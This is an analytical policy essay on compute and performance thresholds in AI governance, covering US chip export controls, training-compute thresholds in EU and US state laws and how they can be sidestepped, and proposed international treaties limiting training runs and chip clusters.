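The Bureau also expected that designers might divide a fast chip into several small ones, each below 4,800, and join them again after export. It therefore restricted chips rated 1,600 or more if their performance density was 5.92 or higher. Performance density is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. An 800-square-millimetre chip rated 16,000 has a density of 20. If it is divided into four, each piece rates 4,000, below the main threshold, but still has a density of 20.

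The Bureau also required chipmakers to notify the government before selling China chips in a band below these levels. The band began at a performance of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia then designed the H20, which rates about 2,370 and has a density of 2.9. It fell just outside the band on both counts, much as the 499-kilometre missile fell just outside the INF Treaty's limits.

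The H20 had only 15 per cent of the H100's processing performance. But the rule no longer limited the links between chips, so Nvidia restored them to full speed. The rule had never limited memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads stored data, so Nvidia raised that above the H100's. Memory bandwidth matters most for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, because the chip has to read through the model's parameters for each new piece of text. A chip that scored low on the rule's measure could therefore still be good at work that AI companies increasingly needed.

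In December 2024 the Bureau added controls on certain high-bandwidth memory, but chips with such memory built in, like the H20, could still go to China. In *The H20 Problem*, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington research institute, warned that Chinese companies were about to receive more than 1.3 million H20s worth over $16 billion. IFP argued that the buyers would probably install them in supercomputers larger than American rules allowed, and that Tencent had probably done so already.

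### Licences, prices and volumes, 2025–2026

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that its H20 chip would need a licence. In July it changed its mind, and in August it agreed to issue licences in return for 15 per cent of the sales revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged their companies from buying the chip.

Later that year Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials had been expected to refuse licence applications for chips below 21,000 in processing performance and 6,500 gigabytes per second in memory bandwidth, but now review them individually. Like the cruiser limit of 1922, the new limits accommodated existing products, and the Bureau named the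 H200 and a rival chip from AMD as examples.

The rule also limits quantity. Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. The 1990s computer limits had no such ceiling, so a buyer could have as many small machines as it could afford. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export, and the Chinese recipient must prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

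Few chips shipped at first. Records released by a House committee show licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026)). Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* that Nvidia had shipped its first H200s to China by late August. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips there. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping and had no plans to resume. According to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, China had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

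Chinese companies that could not legally buy advanced Nvidia chips could instead rent time on them in data centres abroad (TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026)). Limits on a chip's speed cannot prevent this, because the chip never reaches China. On 16 November the Bureau issued a rule meant to stop companies based in countries under American arms embargoes from training advanced models this way. The rule requires data centres and exporters to check who owns and controls their customers. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary saw an increased risk of diversion, and gives companies 90 days to get them (CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026)).

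### Did the limits slow buyers?

The evidence that old limits still restricted buyers is best where the buyer had no other supplier. GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony based on a September 1998 study, concluded that third-tier countries could not get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restriction, and that the machines China, Russia and India had developed themselves were probably limited. The 2,000 MTOPS limit was almost three years old by then, but it could still restrict buyers because the manufacturers of faster machines were all in countries that controlled their export.

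The 2023 limits on chips also burdened buyers. About seven H20s are needed to match the processing performance of one H100, and the buyer must house, power and connect all seven. The 1.3 million H20s in IFP's estimate would equal fewer than 200,000 H100s. If the Bureau had left the 2022 rule unchanged, Chinese companies could have kept buying full-speed H800s.

On the other hand, the 2022 rule mainly changed which chips Nvidia sold in China. For about a year, Chinese companies could still buy chips limited only by slower links to other chips, and programmers can partly make up for slow links by arranging the work so that chips share less data. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, successfully trained its V3 model on one of these chips, the H800. The limit may still have held DeepSeek back, since nobody knows what it would have done with H100s, which have faster links.

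Revising the limit helped when the new number was well below what the leading chips could do, as in 2023. It helped much less in 2000 and 2002, when officials raised the limit to the performance that the market was about to reach. Manufacturers designed products to fit the limit in both cases, so that practice alone does not show that a limit has failed. A tighter rule might also have given China more reason to develop its own chips, and China's refusal to admit the H200s suggests that it now values independence above immediate supply. It is hard to say how much of that policy the American limits caused, because China had sought its own chip industry long before 2022.

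### Suppliers' rules and treaty limits

The computer and chip limits differ from those in arms treaties because the seller's government sets them without the buyer's agreement, so an American agency could rewrite them quickly. The January 2026 rule took effect on the day of publication, without public consultation. Every party to an AI treaty would have to agree to revisions, so the pace of American chip rules is a poor guide to how fast a treaty could adapt.

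The target country's lack of consent also makes evasion easier to justify and harder to detect. A Chinese company that links small machines or rents chips in Malaysia does not break any promise its government made, and China did not have to admit inspectors on American terms. Parties to a treaty could give each other inspection rights that no exporter has.

The two kinds of limit can also have different purposes. American officials used export limits partly to keep other countries behind. A limit with that purpose can rise every year and still succeed if the exporting country's own computers improve as fast. A limit on a dangerous capability has to be based on the computing power that capability requires, even when shops sell faster computers.

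## Training-compute thresholds in AI law, 2023–2026

Since 2023 lawmakers have set thresholds for AI models by training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip, at 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. Reaching 10²⁶, the figure in most American AI laws, would take 10,000 of these chips about a year at full speed.

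### Why lawmakers chose training compute

A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, so it suits a rule meant to apply before anyone uses the model. A language model learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter, one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

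The cost of a training run also rises with its compute. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million in rented chips and a run of 10²⁵ about $7 million, so thresholds at these levels exclude universities and small firms. A cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model. Tests of a model's abilities are a harder basis for a first rule, because they require a finished model and a developer might lower a test score without making the model much weaker.

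The link between compute and danger is weaker. More compute usually lowers a model's error on its training task, lower error usually brings greater abilities, and greater abilities usually bring greater risk. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these correlations is imperfect, which makes compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

### What the laws require

In October 2023 President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the US government about any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report how they protected the model against theft and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. No company had reported a model above 10²⁶ by July 2024. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

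Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as the number of users and the quality of the training data.

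California's governor vetoed a strict bill in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, requires every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

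The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two thresholds and allows 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois followed in July 2026 with definitions that closely track those in the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

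| Law | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Revoked | Secretary of Commerce, while in force |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force | European Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects |
| California | 10²⁶ | In force | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department by 1 January 2027 |
| New York | 10²⁶ | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Legislature, with yearly advice from 2028 |
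| Illinois | 10²⁶ | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Legislature, with yearly advice from 2029 |

None of these laws prohibits training a model above the threshold. They work like the production figures in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which a company may lawfully exceed if it declares its plant. Staying just below 10²⁶ saves a developer some paperwork and scrutiny, which is a weaker incentive than that of the cruiser designers of the 1920s, who built to their limit because they could not lawfully exceed it.

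The three states adopted 10²⁶ after the federal government had abandoned it. This fits Schelling's account of conspicuous numbers, since a power of ten with a precedent is easier to agree on than a newly calculated number. The states also wanted their rules to match, and New York rewrote its law in 2026 to bring it closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

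The threshold is easier to change in the EU than in the American states. The AI Act directs the Commission to amend it as technology develops, whereas the three state legislatures kept that power. New York's new AI office can write regulations and ask for additional reports, but the law does not mention changing the threshold. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the state's emergency management agency can only recommend updates.

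California's Department of Technology must also suggest how to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". It must prefer simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can check. As the largest training runs grow, keeping the definition at the frontier would tend to raise the compute threshold. But the legislature also found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in future, and said that this might require another law.

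### Algorithmic progress

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If it falls *r*-fold a year, a hundredfold reduction takes ln 100 / ln *r* years.

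| Yearly fall | From 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ | From 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ | Operations needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years | 10²⁴ |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months | 2.8 × 10²² |

In two years, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would require slightly more than the European threshold at the slowest rate, and a few thousandths of it at the fastest. Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators might set a threshold at a tenth of the compute today's models require, to leave room for later improvements. That margin would last about two years at the slowest rate and seven months at the fastest.

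Barnett takes the range from three studies published between 2024 and 2026 and does not explain the spread. Much of it probably comes from differences in what researchers count. Some may count only improvements to pre-training, the long first run in which a model learns from a large body of text, while others may also count improvements to post-training, the further training that turns the result into a useful product. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training techniques can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. If pre-training became 3 times more efficient in the same year that developers adopted post-training techniques worth a factor of 20, a researcher who counted both would find a 60-fold improvement, while one who counted only pre-training would find a 3-fold improvement. The larger figure would describe one unusual year and would be a poor basis for a ten-year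 projection.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the capability chosen. Matching last year's best model is easier than reaching a new level of capability, because developers already know that it is possible and can train on the older model's answers. Progress also varies between tasks, so a test of mathematics and a test of general knowledge can give different rates for the same pair of models.

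The price of using a model can fall even when developing it takes as many operations as before, although people often cite falling prices as evidence of algorithmic progress. Suppose a company trains a large model with 10²⁶ operations, uses its answers to train a small one with 10²⁴, and sells the small one at a tenth of the price. The company still had to use 10²⁶ operations first, and a rival without a large model to learn from might not be able to build the small one with 10²⁴. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or competitors cut their margins, neither of which changes the number of operations. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years.

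Algorithmic progress depends on compute, because researchers must run experiments to find and test better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), a study of the innovations behind leading openly available models, infers that restricting compute may slow the erosion of compute thresholds. This could matter for a treaty that limits computing, but not for the present laws, which do not restrict experiments.

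### Training on a larger model's answers

In distillation, a developer has a large model produce many answers and trains a smaller model to imitate them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this as a way to get comparable capabilities with substantially less compute, possibly below a legal threshold. Distillation is a form of substitution because the smaller model benefits from the large model's training run without that run counting toward the smaller model's compute.

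New York's legislature tried to close this gap. Its original bill covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, $5 million bought about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a fourteenth of the main threshold. Because the limit was set in dollars, it would also have allowed more operations each year as chips became cheaper. The 2026 amendments dropped the clause.

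The European law closes part of the gap. A recital, an explanatory passage in the act, includes the generation of synthetic training data in a model's total. A hypothetical large model with a trillion parameters does about two operations per parameter for each token it writes. Producing a trillion tokens of training text would add 2 × 10²⁴ operations to the small model's total, a fifth of the European threshold. The recital does not mention the operations used to train the large model, which may be a hundred times as many.

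Distilled models are common, but it is not well established how much compute distillation saves at a given level of danger. A small model may match its teacher on tests that resemble its training data but fall behind on harder or unfamiliar tasks. Distillation can plausibly defeat a compute threshold, but there is weaker evidence on how often it does.

### Heavy post-training

Heim and Koessler advised lawmakers to count only pre-training compute. At the time, post-training usually took about 1 per cent as many operations as pre-training, though it took 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of among general models. Companies also post-train the same model many times, so if post-training counted, each round could create a new duty to measure and report.

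California, New York and Illinois count the compute used for fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) and other material changes, as well as the original training run. A hypothetical model pre-trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would pass their threshold of 10²⁶ operations if post-training added 14 per cent, for a total of 1.03 × 10²⁶.

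Counting post-training compute toward the threshold prevents a developer from dividing one large run into two stages and counting only the first. It does little about techniques that use little compute but greatly improve performance. Post-training equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute could make a model pre-trained with 10²⁵ operations perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. If that post-training used 1 per cent as many operations as pre-training, the legal total would rise only to 1.01 × 10²⁵.

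The state laws leave another gap when more than one company trains a model. Suppose one company trains an open model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and a second adds 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning. The finished model has used 1.1 × 10²⁶, which makes it a "frontier model" in California. But California defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough compute to reach the threshold, and New York's definition has the same wording. On a literal reading neither company qualifies, so neither would have to report. A court might instead read the text by its purpose, as Harold Tennant did with the gas declaration in 1915.

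### More computation when the model is used

A developer can also use more operations each time the model answers a question, without further training. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and choose the best. Engineers call this inference scaling.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that giving models more computation when they run threatens the whole approach of setting training-compute thresholds, because it could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. He reproduced a chart from ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning test, showing that performance kept rising as computation increased 10,000-fold. But he also noted that an older model given 100,000 times its usual computation might waste most of it, because researchers must first teach a model to use the extra amount.

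*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an illustrative example in which a capability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once needs only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length. A hundredfold reduction would move a model from the American threshold to a tenth of the European one. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) reports that developers already used about four times as many operations for inference as for training, and that a small amount of extra training can make large gains from inference possible.

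Counting inference toward the threshold would be hard. A model's training compute is fixed when training ends, but its inference compute depends on how customers use it. One company might spend a few cents on a question and another thousands of dollars on the same one, so the developer could not know before release which customers would exceed the threshold. Ord suggested keeping the 10²⁶ threshold and adding a lower one. That would cover many models, since about 30 had exceeded 10²⁵ by April 2025.

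Ansari proposes regulating inference directly, for example by requiring cloud companies to monitor use. He judged that 15 of 20 such mechanisms already have a commercial technical basis, though a second reviewer checked only 7 of the ratings and agreed exactly on 5. He found none adequate against a determined state. Barnett notes, less pessimistically, that dangerous amounts of inference may need large clusters that governments could find anyway.

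### Training spread over many sites

Distributed training makes a false declaration easier to hide, but it does not help anyone get under a threshold lawfully, since it does not reduce the number of operations. According to Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, several modest sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out one large run.

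At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 5,000 H100 chips do about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and need some 580 days to reach 10²⁶. Ten such sites would need 58 days if the links between them caused no delay, but real links do, because the sites must regularly exchange training updates. However, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that reinforcement learning needs fewer such exchanges, and Barnett lists 2026 research by leading companies and smaller groups on training efficiently over slow links.

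This weakens one of the original reasons for choosing compute. A cloud company can report that a customer has used 10²⁶ operations in its data centres, but if the customer splits the work evenly among ten companies, each sees only a tenth of it. Regulators today rely mainly on developers' own reports and have little need to find hidden runs, but governments enforcing a ban would have a much greater need to do so.

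### Too many models above the line

A fixed threshold can miss capable models, but it also captures more models as developers spend more on training. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler found one model available in the EU that its developer had officially reported above 10²⁵ operations, and estimates suggested a handful of others. By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10²⁵ and two exceeded 10²⁶, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025).

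They forecast how these numbers would grow by the end of 2028.

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Kumar and Manning assumed that the total computing spent on AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40 per cent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028, leaving the rest for inference and experiments. They divided the training share among models of different sizes in the proportions found among 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023. The database leaves out many lesser models, so the forecast may be too low. It may be too high as a count of regulated models, since developers will not offer all of them in Europe or the United States.

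Many of these models will be ordinary by the standards of their time. The largest run of 2023 in Kumar and Manning's data used 5 × 10²⁵ operations. If the largest run grows 4-fold a year, which Heim and Koessler give as the trend since 2010, it will reach about 5 × 10²⁸ in 2028. A model just above the European threshold would then have been trained with about one five-thousandth of the operations used in the largest run.

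Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. It captures a median of 14 to 16 new models a year throughout the period, so a regulator could plan its staffing. But a developer would need to know the size of its rivals' runs to tell whether the law applied, which conflicts with California's preference for rules a company can apply in advance.

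Whether an ordinary model of 2028 needs watching depends on the purpose of the rule. If algorithms improve 10-fold a year, 10²⁵ operations in 2028 will achieve what would have taken 10³⁰ in 2023, far more than anyone used then. Regulators who want early warning of new and untested abilities have reason to raise the threshold as frontier models use more compute, while those who fear a particular ability, such as expert help with biological weapons, have reason to lower it as that ability takes less compute to achieve. The hypothetical neighbours with rocket launchers faced the same choice between staying level with each other and protecting their cities. Heim and Koessler see reasons to move the threshold in either direction, including raising it if society becomes better at withstanding a given ability.

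### Hooker's criticism and the first-filter reply

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the best-known case against these thresholds, the computer scientist Sara Hooker called them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that people overestimate their ability to predict which abilities will appear at a given scale.

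Heim and Koessler replied the next month that Hooker had misjudged what the thresholds are for. On their account, a threshold is a first filter that picks out models for closer study, and tests then determine what safeguards those models need. A crude filter is acceptable if its mistakes do little harm, and the European law lets a provider ask to be released from the stricter duties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that a company wrongly included in a registration rule mainly faces extra paperwork. The paper calls for much more careful analysis before governments use the same proxy to stop companies from releasing models.

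This reply deals well with harmless models above the threshold but less well with dangerous models below it, because nobody has to run the second test on those. Heim and Koessler expected the relationship between compute and risk to weaken gradually, and thought post-training was unlikely to let a model skip several generations of growth in compute. Inference scaling has since made that expectation less secure, and algorithmic progress near the top of Barnett's range would do the same.

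The disagreement had narrowed by 2026. Ansari accepts Hooker's point that training compute no longer determines what the best models can do, but still calls thresholds a useful first screen. Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, who catalogued ways to evade them in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), describe them as a simple and clean but imprecise way to select models for attention. Few of these writers now defend compute as a sufficient measure, and the open question is how to identify the models it misses.

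The European law lets the Commission designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Like the general purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention, this power lets officials act when a dangerous item falls outside the numerical limits, though they must first learn that the item exists. The American state laws have no equivalent. California and Illinois encourage but do not require developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below 10²⁶ operations.

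## Thresholds in proposed international AI agreements, 2023–2026

No international agreement sets a numerical limit on AI training, whether on computing power or anything else. By early December 2026 governments had announced only talks and principles. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions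 made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The prime minister's office listed its subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, none of which requires a limit on computing power.

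The numbers come from researchers, who have published proposals since 2023.

### Four proposals, a thousandfold apart

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that four specified thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) set the lowest. The other three proposals with thresholds, all in their 2025 versions, are Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

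| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Training monitored or licensed above (FLOP) | Clusters banned above (FLOP per second) | Clusters monitored or licensed above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | none | 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ (about 10,000 H100s) | 10¹⁷ (about 100 H100s) |
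| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ (about 100,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ (about 1,000 H100s) |

A ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP would have allowed almost all the models available in April 2025, while a ban above 10²⁴ would have stopped developers from training anything on the scale of the largest 30. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the slowest rate in Barnett's range, an ability that first required 10²⁷ FLOP would require only 10²⁴ about six years later.

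Part of the disagreement is about how cautious to be, because nobody knows how much compute produces a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues argue that setting the number too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. They would rather limit a model's abilities, but no one can reliably predict these before training, so they use compute as a proxy.

Three of the proposals set a lower threshold for scrutiny and a higher one for prohibition, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention has companies declare some quantities of chemicals and caps others. The limits on speed resemble the American computer export controls, but their purpose is different. Combined with a limit on the total, they give other governments a minimum time in which to notice a forbidden run. At 10¹⁹ operations a second, a developer would need 10⁸ seconds, or more than three years, to reach 10²⁷ operations. At Aguirre's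 higher speed limit, it would need only 116 days.

### A ban at 10²⁴

The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is the most detailed of the four. They fear that artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction, and they want to postpone its development, possibly for decades. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition whose Executive Council would at first consist of only those two countries.

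Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. They would not restrict runs below 10²². For runs between these limits, a developer would have to submit its code, data and an estimate of its compute in advance. An American and a Chinese inspector at the data centre would each have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only training methods on an approved list. The coalition's technical staff could examine the model as it trained and order a pause. They could also grant exceptions, even above 10²⁴, for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

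Developers can train on numbers of different lengths, and two operations on 8-bit numbers amount to roughly one on 16-bit numbers. To prevent developers from halving their total by switching to shorter or longer numbers, the draft counts either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

Existing models were harder to limit. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and had released many of them openly, so nobody could stop people from using those. The draft instead limits any further training of these models to 10²³ operations. Similarly, the 1922 naval treaty let navies add up to 3,000 tons to an old battleship, but only for protection.

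The allowance of 10²³ operations for post-training may be generous. By Heim and Koessler's figures, post-training can greatly improve a model with about 1 per cent as many operations as pre-training, or about 10²³ for a model pre-trained with 10²⁵. The list of approved methods would have to prevent the large improvements that this limit allows.

The draft also does not specify whether operations from successive training runs on the same model are added together. If they are not, a developer could train a model in ten runs of 9 × 10²¹ operations each and never have to report it. The draft's definition of training also does not include the operations a large model uses to generate training text for a smaller one, which the European law counts.

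### Sixteen chips

A limit on total operations is hard to check if anyone can own the chips to exceed it. The draft therefore requires members to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored site. Members would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would then have to update the register at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected.

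This rule avoids two weaknesses of the export controls. Linking small machines would not help a buyer, because the draft counts all the chips in one place or on one fast network together and forbids members from splitting up clusters to evade the rule. Reducing one specification while keeping the other, as Nvidia did with the H800, would not help either, because the draft covers any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing speed or memory.

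Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, working on 8-bit numbers at half their rated speed, need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. One can use the same assumptions to calculate how long a larger, hidden site would need to reach the threshold for each proposed ban.

| Hidden H100s | To 10²⁴ | To 10²⁵ | To 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years |
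| 100 | 117 days | 3 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 117 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites with about 10,000 H100 chips or more. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooler as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. A computer program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

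Governments could therefore enforce a ban at 10²⁷ largely by watching for big sites, since a hidden cluster too small for satellites to identify would take years to exceed that threshold. At 10²⁴, a cluster of 1,000 chips could break the agreement in less than two weeks. The lower threshold leaves more margin if dangerous models turn out to need little compute, but enforcing it depends on informants, sales records and inspections to find small sites.

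Those methods have gaps too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data linking 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. They think researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. New chips are easier to track because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all the advanced processors, and three companies make the special memory they need. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single study of public data. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government might hide a larger site by disguising it.

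The draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours, but every member of the Executive Council must agree to an inspection. As written, China or the United States could block inspections on its own territory. Both would also gather their own intelligence to check compliance, but neither could force the other to open a building.

### Who could move the number

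Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and expect them to change. The head of the coalition's technical body could immediately change the training limits, the 16-chip limit or the boundaries of forbidden research if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either government could veto it.

This would be far faster than the 600 days that parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took to add the Novichok agents to their lists. After those 30 days, however, the old limit would return if the two governments disagreed. The drafters value this rule because it would prevent either government from relaxing a limit alone, but it would also let either one block a tighter limit, which algorithmic progress would call for.

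The technical body would also test models from the monitored range to learn what a given amount of compute could achieve. The naval treaties created no body to measure how much fighting power designers were getting from each ton. Developers in the monitored range could use only approved methods, so the tests would not show how much more a secret programme might get from the same number of operations by using a better method.

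Scher and colleagues identify precedents for most of their provisions.

| Provision | Earlier device |
|---|---|
| Limit on the size of each training run | 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests, agreed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1974 |
| Limit below what developers already use | Scrapping of battleships in 1922; warhead cuts in START I |
| Register of chip clusters | Ship inventories of 1922; exchange of site data under START I |
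| Ban on hiding activities from satellites | SALT I and the ABM Treaty |
| Monitoring of chip factories | Inspectors at the gates of missile factories under the INF Treaty |
| Challenge inspections | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Conference every three years to review the agreement | Five-yearly reviews of the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons |

The comparison with 1922 is loose. Navies scrapped ships because the treaty capped their total tonnage. A limit on one training run is closer to the treaty's 35,000-ton ceiling on each battleship, and every ship they kept except *Hood* was below that ceiling. Countries have accepted deep cuts in how many weapons they own, but the 1922 case does not show them accepting a size limit below their best existing designs.

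### Restricting research to protect the number

A limit on training compute would lose its meaning in the same way as the two neighbours' launcher count. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, after five years a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what took 2.4 × 10²⁶ when the agreement began.

Lowering the limit to match would soon make it unenforceable. After five years it would have to be about 4 × 10²¹, which 16 H100s could reach in three days. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case. They propose restricting research to slow the improvement itself.

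Members would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on more advanced or efficient AI chips. A division of the technical body would decide which research to monitor and which to prohibit. Members could not fund, publish, teach or host prohibited research. Members would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, could continue.

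The drafters admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They defend it here mainly by arguing that a limit on compute alone would not stop AI from becoming more capable. They add that progress can come in jumps, citing an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. A jump on that scale would give inspectors little warning. A method outside deep learning, the present approach of training large neural networks, might need so little compute that the thresholds would not matter.

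Scher and colleagues argue that the knowledge is not too widespread to control, because the leading companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical, and most researchers want legal, paid work. Broader rules would cover many more people, since the main chip companies have about a million employees. Scher and colleagues concede in the draft that it would be difficult to verify compliance by small groups working on alternatives to deep learning with ordinary computers.

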